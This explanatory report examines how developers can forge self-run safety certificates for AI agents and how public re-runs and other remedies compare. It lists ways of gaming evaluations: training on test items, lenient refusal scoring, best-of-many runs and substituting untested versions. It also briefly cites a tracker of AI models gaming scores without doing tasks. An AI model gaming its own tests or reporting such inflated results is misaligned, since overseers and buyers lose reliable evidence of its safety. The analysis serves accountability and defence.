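# Self-run software safety certificates: how they can be forged, and how public re-runs, challenge bonds, trusted hardware and independent testers compare as remedies

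## What a self-run safety certificate states and what its signature proves

A self-run safety certificate is a software developer's signed statement that its product passed a safety test the developer ran itself. The product may be an ordinary program, but in most current cases it is an AI model or an agent (a model connected to tools so that it can run code, send mail or operate a computer by itself). Customers and regulators use the statement to decide whether to rely on the product, though hardly any of them watched the test.

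NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government agency's report on holding AI developers to account, cites a definition of certification that requires an independent body to find that a system meets criteria fixed in advance. A self-run certificate doesn't meet this definition, because the developer signs for itself. The developer also has a reason to inflate the result, because its sales depend on it.

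### The parts of a certificate

In an invented example, a company sells an agent that does office work on a customer's computer. Large customers want assurance that the agent refuses harmful requests, such as a request to write an email that tricks a colleague into revealing a password. The company tests the agent on 500 harmful requests and certifies that the agent refused at least 97% of them.

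The *artifact* is what is tested, and it consists of the exact program, model weights (the numbers that training produced), configuration and system prompt (the standing instructions that the agent receives before any user's request). If an engineer deletes one line of the system prompt, the agent may refuse different things, and the company then has a different artifact under the same product name. The *test set* is the file of 500 requests. The *harness* is the code that feeds each request to the artifact, collects the answer and scores it. Scoring involves some judgement, since an agent can decline in its first sentence and help in its fourth, so the scoring rule is also part of the test.

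A *run* is one pass of the harness through the whole test set. It happens once, on a particular machine, and leaves only files containing a log of the answers and a *score*. The *pass mark* determines whether that score is a pass or a fail. The company writes all this down, adds its *signature*, and then sells a *product* under the certificate, perhaps for months and perhaps from servers that no customer can inspect. Customers also have to trust the separate claim that the product is still the same as the artifact.

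In the example the agent is not good enough. These are the fixed numbers:

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in the test set | 500 |
| Pass mark | 97% refused (485 requests) |
| True refusal rate | 95% (475 requests on average) |
| Cost of one run | $200 |
| Cost of a full outside check, with labour | $2,000 |
| Value of the certificate to the developer | $1,000,000 |

On average, the agent falls ten refusals short of the required 485. If it has an independent 5% chance of failing to refuse each request, an honest run will still reach 485 about one time in fifty. Otherwise, the honest company gets no certificate and loses a million dollars' worth of business.

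### Hashes and signatures

The company can identify its artifact by a hash, a fixed-length string computed from a file's contents. If it gave only a name such as "version 4.2", outsiders could not check which file the name referred to. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters, whether the file holds a single word or a terabyte of model weights. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. The company can therefore list the hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the test set, the harness and the log without publishing any of them. Anyone who later obtains one of the files can hash it and check whether the result matches the certificate.

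A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a program generates together. The company keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign a certificate, the company's software hashes the text and computes the signature from that hash and the private key. A reader's software then uses the public key to check the signature against the certificate. The check passes only if somebody who held the private key signed exactly that text, so it fails if a middleman changes a number in the certificate from 475 to 485.

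A valid signature establishes who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. It identifies the company reliably only if the published key belongs to the company and nobody has stolen the matching private key. Under those conditions, a fraudster cannot issue certificates in the company's name, and the company will find it hard to deny later what it promised.

Neither fact is evidence about the run. An employee could skip the test, type that the agent refused 490 of 500 requests, and sign. The signing software takes only a text and a key as inputs, so the reader's signature check would succeed just as it would for an honest certificate. Adding a hash of the log doesn't solve this, because the employee can write the log by hand and hash that. The hash would keep the company from swapping the log for another one unnoticed, but it wouldn't show the reader where the log came from.

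The signature ties the developer to a definite claim that somebody might show to be false. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) explained early on why this matters for AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that published ethics principles bind nobody and that outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer follows them. They said developers should instead make verifiable claims, which they defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". The evidence has to make a claim more or less likely, but it need not be a mathematical proof.

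By that definition, "the artifact with this hash refused at least 485 of these 500 requests" is a good claim, and much better than "we take safety seriously". But if the company keeps the weights, the requests and the harness to itself, the claim is falsifiable only in principle, because no outsider can test it. Brundage and colleagues recognized this problem and recommended, among other things, outside audits, secure hardware, bounties for people who find flaws, and public funding for computing power so that academics could check industry's claims. But their list of possible forms of auditing is lenient enough to include an internal audit after which the developer publishes some subset of the results, which is very nearly a self-run certificate.

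### Where developers certify themselves today

AI laboratories report their own safety tests in system cards, the long reports they publish alongside new models. The parts on agentic safety closely resemble the invented example. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports tests of whether the model will help with malicious coding and computer use. On one set of cyber-related cases, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than the previous model, and that it also refuses more harmless ones. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 covers the same topics. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious agentic requests at rates comparable to those of recent Claude models. All three summaries of agentic safety open with "We ran evaluations".

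A laboratory that reports its own model's over-refusals is evidently not publishing only favorable results. This adds some credibility, but it doesn't let readers check the favorable results. A claim such as "comparable to recent models" is also harder to refute than a count out of 500.

System cards began as a custom, but European Union law explicitly provides for self-assessment. The AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, requires a conformity assessment for uses it classes as high-risk, to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, follow a procedure called internal control, without a notified body (an officially designated outside assessor). Makers of biometric systems may choose the same procedure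 only if they have fully applied the EU's recognised standards or specifications.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the EU AI Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, on paper or electronically, and keeps it available to national authorities for ten years. Under the amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider assumes responsibility for compliance "by drawing up" the declaration. The Act therefore uses the signature only to establish whom the authorities should pursue if the declaration turns out to be false, which a signature can do. The Act also requires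 a new assessment after any substantial modification, so the legislators recognized that a product can come to differ from what its provider assessed.

Providers do not have to make these declarations yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements and the providers' duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I. The legislators' stated reason was that technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late.

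Europe is taking a similar approach to ordinary software. The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for "products with digital elements". Under the basic procedure in Better Regulation's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures* (2024), the manufacturer declares "on its sole responsibility" that the product meets them. Most products will follow this default procedure, and higher-risk products will face stricter ones, according to CRA Guide's *Product categories*. Manufacturers have had to report under the Act since 11 September 2026, and the whole Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

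The United States had a comparable scheme for software that federal agencies buy. Under a policy from September 2022, vendors attested that they followed a set of secure development practices, and a standard form for this followed in March 2024. The White House budget office withdrew the requirement in January 2026, and MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* quotes its director calling the processes "unproven and burdensome". Lipner's *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written on behalf of SAFECode, a software security association that he directs, argues that the form was no great burden and faults it for covering only some of the practices in the government's own framework. Agencies may still ask for the form, as Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains. Neither complaint was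 that vendors had signed falsely. But because vendors attested to practices and not to a test result, even a truthful form did not show how secure the software was.

### Why developers go on testing themselves

Cost is one reason, but the example suggests that it may not be the main one. The outside check costs $2,000, which is ten times the cost of a run but only 0.2% of what the certificate is worth. The cost matters more to a company that changes its system prompt every week and would need a new check each time. Brundage and colleagues left open whether the audited developer, the industry's large firms or taxpayers should pay.

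Speed probably matters more. A developer can repeat its own test whenever it likes, but for an outside test it has to find a tester, brief them and give them access. NTIA records the objection that mandatory licensing before release would slow new products and even the correction of errors in products already on the market. Other commenters feared that it would protect large incumbents from smaller rivals. These objections concern a legal duty to obtain permission, which is more demanding than an outside test, but both cause delay.

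A useful outside check needs the weights, the system prompt and the requests, which may be the most valuable files the company owns, so the company has reason to keep them secret. Brundage and colleagues call developers' worries about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse "justifiable", but warn that such worries can become an incentive to evade scrutiny. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is acting on those worries or evading scrutiny.

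The last reason is that the people who built the agent know where it tends to fail and already hold the logs. Lipner makes the same point about ordinary software, where a firm with a mature security programme produces most of the evidence in the course of its work. Outside assessors may know less. In the European Commission's *Recital 125*, EU legislators justify internal control by citing the "current experience" of professional certifiers and the different nature of the risks, and they limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment later, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

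None of these reasons will go away soon, and developers will have to test their products anyway. NTIA holds that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. But the party supplying the proof gains a million dollars if others believe it.

Four remedies would give other people more evidence than the developer's word. In public re-running, the developer publishes the artifact, the test set and the harness so that anyone can repeat the test and compare the scores. With a challenge bond, the developer deposits money and forfeits it if a challenger shows the certificate to be false. With trusted hardware, the developer runs the test in an isolated part of a processor, and the chip uses a key it holds to sign a statement of which code is running there. With independent testing, an outside party repeats the test on a system the developer does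 not control.

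## The points at which a self-run certificate can be forged

A developer forges a certificate when it obtains one that states a result the named product did not earn on the named test. The company in the example needs its agent to refuse 97% of harmful requests, but the agent refuses only 95%. The company can forge a passing certificate in five ways. A sixth method falls outside this definition of forgery but misleads buyers just as effectively.

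| What the company does | Rough cost | What an investigator could find | Outright lie needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents the score | Almost nothing | No log, or a doctored one | Yes |
| Tests one version and sells another | $200 | Hashes that don't match | Yes, unless the product changed later |
| Alters the harness or the scoring rule | A few hours' work and $200 | The code itself | Only if the certificate misdescribes the rule |
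| Trains the agent on the test | A short training run and $200 | A score that drops when someone rewords the requests | No |
| Publishes the best of many runs | About $10,000 | Logs and computing bills from the discarded runs | No |
| Chooses an easy test | $200 for each test tried | The test itself, if the company publishes it | No |

The $200 is the price of one run in the example.

### Inventing the score

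The easiest way to forge a certificate is to invent the results, as when an employee types in 490 refusals without running any tests. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes cryptographic proofs as a remedy for invented results.

A careful forger would also prepare a log in case an auditor asks for one. This takes little work because the agent actually refuses about 475 of the requests, so the company can run the test once and rewrite the ten or so answers it needs, leaving the rest genuine. An outsider who repeats the test on the same artifact will probably get about 475 and become suspicious, but one who doesn't have the artifact can examine only the log.

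Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, is a rare case where investigators measured how often invented results were approved. In 2010 manufacturers certified most of the products themselves. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Its investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones, and all four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 nonexistent products with made-up efficiency figures. Officials approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

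Energy Star approved a computer monitor from the investigators' fake company within 30 minutes. The figures for the company's dehumidifier beat the best listed product by 20%, so someone at Energy Star emailed to check them. The program approved the dehumidifier when the company replied that the figures were right. The investigators also submitted a gas-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, which they described as "surprisingly quiet". Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the label with the Department of Energy, later said that probably nobody had read the description. The automated system flagged an application for human review only if its energy figures looked odd.

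Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after finding that its supposed tester had never tested it, and they rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. But for a room air cleaner, they accepted an email in place of the safety laboratory's file number. The fake company's website pictured the air cleaner as a space heater with a feather duster attached. The requirement for an outside test therefore worked only when officials checked with the tester.

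GAO tested only how products get into the program, not the checks that officials said they ran on products already in shops. The 15 approvals it obtained also don't measure how many real manufacturers lied.

### Testing one version and selling another

Suppose the company adds a paragraph to the system prompt telling the agent to decline anything doubtful. The agent now refuses 490 of the 500 requests, but it also refuses to draft warning letters and fraud-awareness training, and the first customers to try it complain. So the company certifies the version with the added paragraph but sells the earlier version without it.

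Anyone who has the files of the product in use could detect the substitution by checking the hashes, but customers who reach the agent over the internet don't have those files. South and colleagues point out that the provider has an ongoing motive to substitute a different model, since a better one may cost more to run. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in renting computers, where the owner can run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results.

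*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by users' votes, did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard matched the version the developer offered to the public, so a substitution of this kind was possible.

A company can also end up selling an untested version without deciding to cheat. This happens if it edits its system prompt every week and still has January's certificate on its website in March. It has lied only if the website claims that the certificate covers the current version. Comparing hashes won't detect a product that behaves differently under test, because the tested and sold versions can have the same hash.

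### Altering the harness or the scoring rule

On an average run the agent fails to refuse 25 requests. If in ten of those cases it opens with "I can't help with that" and then helps anyway, a harness that checks only the first sentence will score all ten as refusals, and the refusal count will rise from 475 to 485. The company could also raise the count by scoring crashes and timeouts as refusals, arguing that an agent that crashed did nothing harmful.

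An error in a scoring rule can be large and still escape notice. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report one in the LM Evaluation Harness, a public testing tool from the research group EleutherAI. They gave the harness the official solutions to a set of mathematics problems, and it marked only about 70% of them correct. They worked with the developers to fix the fault and warned that scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. The error was accidental and lowered scores, so nobody gained from it. But it went unnoticed in public code, and a company's private harness gets much less scrutiny.

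An outsider who can get hold of the code can see what the company did, but proving dishonesty is harder. If the certificate discloses the first-sentence rule, the company hasn't lied and can defend the rule as a matter of judgement. LG Electronics had a similar dispute with the Department of Energy, which ordered it in January 2010 to remove the Energy Star label from some of its refrigerators. According to GAO, the two sides were soon in court over which methods were allowed for measuring energy use.

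### Training on the test

The company owns the 500 requests, so it can train the agent to refuse each one. The agent may then refuse nearly all 500 and still comply with a new harmful request from a customer's employee.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much training on a test's own questions inflates scores. They trained small language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. With around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. Scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and also when they changed the numbers but kept the wording. The models had therefore memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics.

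These models had at most 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, and 100 copies is a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more realistic experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an existing model about twenty times larger. A version given additional training on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% over six tests. A version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the tests themselves averaged 53.3%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. The contaminated version therefore got more than half of the third version's improvement over the first, with about 1% of the third version's data.

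All these experiments used mathematics or science questions, and none measured refusals. Refusals are probably easier to memorize, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that models reproduce short memorized answers more reliably than long ones, and a refusal can be a single sentence.

If an agent was trained on the test questions, its score drops when somebody rewords them, though an investigator needs access to the agent to check. The drop doesn't show intent, because test questions circulate on the web and get into training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. They add that an outside tester who sends questions through the developer's own service reveals them to the developer.

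Legitimate training is also hard to distinguish from training to the test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on conversations from Chatbot Arena and then tested it on ArenaHard, a separate set of similar questions. When they raised the Arena share of the training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A company that trains its agent on harmful requests like those in its test is doing ordinary safety work and also inflating its score, and it may not know how much of the improvement reflects a safer agent.

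### Publishing the best of many runs

Suppose the company leaves everything alone. It runs the proper harness on the proper artifact, gets 473, deletes the log and runs the test again. If the agent has an independent 95% chance of refusing each request, the chance that a single run reaches the pass mark is

P(at least 485 of 500) = Σ C(500, k) × 0.95^k × 0.05^(500−k), summed from k = 485 to k = 500,

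where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose which k requests the agent refuses. The sum comes to 0.0199, or about 2%. The chance of at least one pass in n runs is 1 − (1 − 0.0199)^n.

| Runs | Cost | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 2% |
| 10 | $2,000 | 18% |
| 50 | $10,000 | 63% |
| 100 | $20,000 | 87% |
| 150 | $30,000 | 95% |

A company that stops at its first pass will need about 50 runs on average (1 ÷ 0.0199), which cost about $10,000, or 1% of what the certificate is worth. The certificate omits the 49 or so failed runs, but every number the company publishes is true. The artifact with that hash did refuse 485 of those 500 requests, and the log is genuine.

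The engineers may not feel that they are cheating. An agent with a true refusal rate of 97% would score below 485 in about 43% of runs, so a team that sees 483 can sincerely blame bad luck and run the test again.

The calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail any request on any run. Real agents tend to fail on particular requests. If this one always fails the same 20, it can never score above 480, however often the company repeats the test. The company would then have to vary something else, for instance by drawing 500 new requests from a larger pool each time or by testing many slightly different versions of the agent.

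Singh and colleagues documented that some developers could privately test many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they preferred. Visitors to the site type a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. The researchers collected votes from the site between January and March 2025 and traced 27 private versions to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

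The researchers also tested this themselves by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with models from four other companies or groups ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance explains the gap, and a developer who could keep the higher score would benefit from that chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The highest of several noisy scores is on average higher than any single one, so keeping only the highest certainly biases the result upward. The size of that bias is uncertain, because the paper's simulations put the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty versions in another.

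Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they studied, and they disclosed this. They never saw the scores of Meta's private versions. Trask and colleagues later wrote that Meta had published the top scorer of the 27, but the original data show only that Meta had many attempts and was free to choose among them.

Choosing among versions is also a normal part of development, and the highest scorer may really be the best. An honest company would test its chosen version again, on requests it hadn't used to choose it, and publish that score.

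Outsiders could count the attempts on Chatbot Arena because the voting took place on a third party's website. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every result, which it could do because every entry passed through it. When a company tests on its own machines, only its own logs and computing bills record the failed runs.

### Choosing an easy test

The company could also write 500 blunter requests. Most agents will refuse "write me a virus", but they are more likely to comply when asked for a polite email that gets a colleague to confirm a password. If the agent refuses 490 of the blunt requests, its score on the named test is accurate, so this isn't forgery under the definition. It still misleads a buyer who reads only "refused 98% of harmful requests".

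Energy Star made this mistake as a certifier. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), a follow-up to the undercover investigation, reports that the program had qualified some products by the power they used on standby rather than the power they used when switched on.

AI developers have many tests to choose from. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a public tracker from the security company Gray Swan that compares AI systems on 17 criteria. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst of the systems reported on how often a model games its score without doing the task, at 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did very well on how often malicious instructions hidden in a prompt succeed, at 2.3%. These are different models, so the figures don't show how much one product's results vary, but they do show that a developer could publish a flattering number and leave out an embarrassing one. Running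 many tests also raises the chance of passing one by luck. A product with only a 2% chance of passing each of 17 unrelated tests will pass at least one about 29% of the time.

### What forgery costs honest developers

Suppose a rival spends $600,000 making its agent safe enough to pass honestly. If buyers trust certificates, the rival gains $1,000,000 and comes out $400,000 ahead. But if buyers learn that half of all certificates are forged and can't tell which, they may discount every certificate by half. The honest rival then gains only $500,000 and ends up $100,000 behind, while the company that spent $10,000 on repeated runs still comes out $490,000 ahead.

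The honest rival will then stop improving its agent or start forging. Either way, the share of true certificates falls, buyers trust certificates even less, and the next honest developer gains less from being honest. Economists describe the same pattern in the used-car market, where sellers of sound cars withdraw because buyers offer everyone the price of a doubtful car.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that helps firms obtain security certifications, of supplying clients with fake ones. Delve denies it. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says that companies may struggle to judge a certification report just by reading it, and that nobody can tell how common the alleged practices are. It advises buyers to ask what the report covered, when the testing took place and how independent the auditor was. Honest suppliers will also have to answer these questions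 at their own expense.

But buyers don't always discount for the risk of forgery. Real companies found two of the fake Energy Star manufacturers on the program's website and contacted them to place orders. In 2011, a year after the investigation became public, many participants told GAO that they needed the label to sell in many markets. Buyers who never hear of forgeries keep paying full price, and an honest manufacturer then loses sales to rivals who got the same label for less.

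The repair also cost money. From January 2011, Energy Star required third-party certification for every product. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*, manufacturers could still test in their own laboratories if an outsider witnessed or supervised the work. Energy Star also aimed to have at least 10% of certified models retested. Some manufacturers told GAO that they were considering cutting back their participation because of the cost. Any that left for that reason would have left over a check that honest firms had never needed, though GAO interviewed only 23 manufacturers and warned that their views may not be typical.

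### Whether reputation and liability deter forgery

A defender of self-run certificates can reply that forgery is a foolish risk. A developer caught inventing results may lose all its customers, and the certificate it signed is evidence against it. A large company with many products has far more to lose than one certificate.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely the forger is to be caught. In the example, forgery by repeated runs earns about $990,000 after costs. If one forger in twenty is caught, the penalty has to exceed about $19.8 million to make forgery unprofitable. A large laboratory might well lose that much. A startup that will close without the certificate can't lose more than it has, so the threat does little to deter it.

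Energy Star officials relied on legal deterrence. They told GAO that manufacturers would fear prosecution under the False Statements Act, which some application forms mentioned. GAO replied that these forms cited the wrong title of the US Code, and that many of the program's documents didn't mention the law. The investigators had no prosecution to fear, so their success doesn't show that the threat failed to deter real manufacturers, only that little else would have stopped a manufacturer who wasn't deterred.

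Officials also counted on competitors to test each other's products, and there is some evidence that they did. Complaints from competitors led to the government's 2008 agreement with LG over how to test its refrigerators. In January 2010 the manufacturer Haier settled a separate federal investigation of four freezer models and agreed to repair them for free. A defective part may have caused the freezers' excess energy use, so competitors and regulators can catch honest errors as well as lies. A competitor can buy a freezer and measure its energy use, but the office agent is harder to check. Its competitors may be able to buy access to it, but they don't have the 500 requests or the harness, and they can't tell whether the version they reach is the one the company tested.

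Reputational penalties can follow quickly once an accusation is public. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that the investment firm Y Combinator parted ways with Delve about a month after the first post. Delve's chief executive apologized to customers for growing too fast and offered free repeat audits, but insisted that the accusations were false. The company says they came from someone who bought its service under false pretences and took internal data. If so, the case came to light through a leak rather than a buyer noticing something wrong in a certificate. The split came before anyone had established the facts, so an honest company could have suffered the same penalty.

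Liability deters outright lies best. If a company invents a score or secretly substitutes another product, its files will contradict the signed certificate, and a prosecutor who gets them can prove the lie. If the company reports only the best of fifty runs, its files will match every number in the certificate, and a lawyer would have to argue that leaving out the other runs misled buyers. Buyers could make that case easier by refusing any certificate that doesn't state how many times the developer ran the test. The company would then have to disclose all fifty runs or lie, though only its own records could prove that a claim of "one run" was false.

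## Public re-running and what it can refute

Public re-running gives outsiders evidence that doesn't depend on the company's own records, because anyone who doubts the score can repeat the test.

### What a stranger needs to repeat the test

In practice, publishing the artifact, the test set and the harness isn't enough. To repeat the office agent's test, a stranger needs:

- the artifact, or *pinned access*, meaning a connection to one exact version that the company promises not to change
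- the 500 requests
- the harness, including the scoring rule
- the exact version of the scoring model and its instructions, if a second language model judges the answers
- the settings, such as the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how far chance enters the choice of words
- the versions of the supporting software, and the type and number of processors
- the raw outputs, meaning all 500 answers and the score that each received

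Developers should publish the raw outputs. If a company reports 486 refusals and an outsider re-runs the test and gets 474, the two need both sets of answers to find out which requests had different outcomes.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that machine set-up can also change scores on agentic coding tests by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the gap between the top models. For example, an agent that runs out of memory fails a task it might otherwise have finished. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents' work in a computer terminal, adopted Anthropic's method and has time, processor and memory limits that shouldn't affect the score.

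Published tests also go out of date when the outside software they rely on changes, as Buchanan, Linderman and Re point out in *Benchmarks as Software*. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing these defects raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking. A company that used the old version and a stranger who used the new one could therefore honestly report quite different scores.

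Even when the harness's source code is public, a stranger may be unable to confirm that the certified program came from it. Many programs are compiled before they run, and compilers often write the date or a folder name into the compiled file. Two people who compile the same source then get files with different hashes, and a stranger can't easily tell whether a difference comes from a harmless date or a changed scoring rule. In a *reproducible build*, the developer fixes the compiler version, the date and anything else that could vary, so that anyone who repeats the build gets a bit-identical program. The stranger can then compile the published source and compare the result's hash with the one in the certificate. A match shows that the certified program came from the published source, though not that the company ran it. Hardware attestation relies on the same technique.

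### Why the same model gives different answers

Even with all of these files, a stranger may not get the same answers. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one, partly by chance if the temperature is above zero. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so one would expect identical answers.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this expectation. The researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

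Re-runs of the same request to a model can differ because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces, and its software chooses the split partly by how many requests it is handling at once (the batch size). On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. This rarely matters unless two tokens are almost equally likely. Then a tiny difference can change which token is chosen and all the text that follows.

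Hardware adds more variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across those combinations. Because the set is so small, a few changed answers move the score a lot.

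Agents probably vary more than models that answer once, because an early difference changes every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent attempts at software repair tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen, and substantial variation remained at temperature zero. The office agent misses its pass mark by only two points, so variation of this size could change its result.

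### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, with a smaller model and 1,000 short answers, the ordinary software took 26 seconds. The new version took 55 seconds, or 42 after one improvement.

Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely:

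- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models, and measured an average slowdown of about 34%.
- *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request out of 11 needed identical answers, output for the whole batch fell by 56%.
- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, measured losses of up to 74% of output in the equivalent mode of vLLM, another such program. Their own method keeps the fast routines but always fills the batch to the same size, and it produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's mode.
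- *EigenAI* (2026) gives an increase in response time of only about 1.8%, but the figure comes from the system's own builders.

If the whole $200 in the example pays for computing time, an identical-answer run would cost about $204 by EigenAI's figure, $270 by LMSYS's and $770 at the worst loss that Zhao and colleagues measured. Even $770 is less than 0.1% of what the certificate is worth, so cost is a weak excuse for skipping such a run if a company wants others to be able to check its log.

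These modes don't always produce identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the numbers from which a model chooses its next token, down to the last bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups in vLLM and SGLang matched every time, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four showed mismatches in every kind of comparison. One vLLM set-up matched in none of 90 comparisons in which the software split long prompts differently. A mismatch in these numbers doesn't always change the words the model produces. Qin and colleagues' own software passed all 5,488 comparisons over seven models, but they tested it on one GPU at a time and don't claim that results match across hardware or compiler versions. For now, a stranger who wants identical answers will probably need the same type of chip as the company.

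If repeating a request always produced the same answer, a doctored log would be easy to expose. Suppose the company rewrote ten answers to raise its score from 475 to 485 out of 500. A stranger who repeats 150 of the requests, chosen at random, has about a 97% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a single mismatch would show that the log was altered. Repeating the 150 requests costs $60 at ordinary speed.

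The original result may have been lucky even if a re-run gives identical answers. If the software makes its random choices from a starting number, called a seed, repeating the test with the company's seed reproduces the same choices. The company could try seeds until one passes and publish that one. To detect this, whoever re-runs the test has to use new seeds and compare the scores. Alternatively, the seed could come from a public random draw held after the company has published the artifact's hash.

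### Two scores for one model

The choice of harness can change a score far more than rounding does. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

For the lower score, ARC Prize used its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. For the higher one it used a harness with features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fair comparison is within one setting:

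| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both scores are genuine, and ARC Prize labels them and publicly documents both harnesses, but readers can easily miss the label. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9% spread alongside 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. TNW admits making the same comparison in its own coverage. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these features improved Sol's results.

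If a certificate gave only "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3", a stranger who re-ran the test with the standard harness could wrongly accuse an honest company that had used a different one. A dishonest company could also dismiss a failed re-run by blaming the stranger's harness. Putting the harness's hash in the certificate prevents both.

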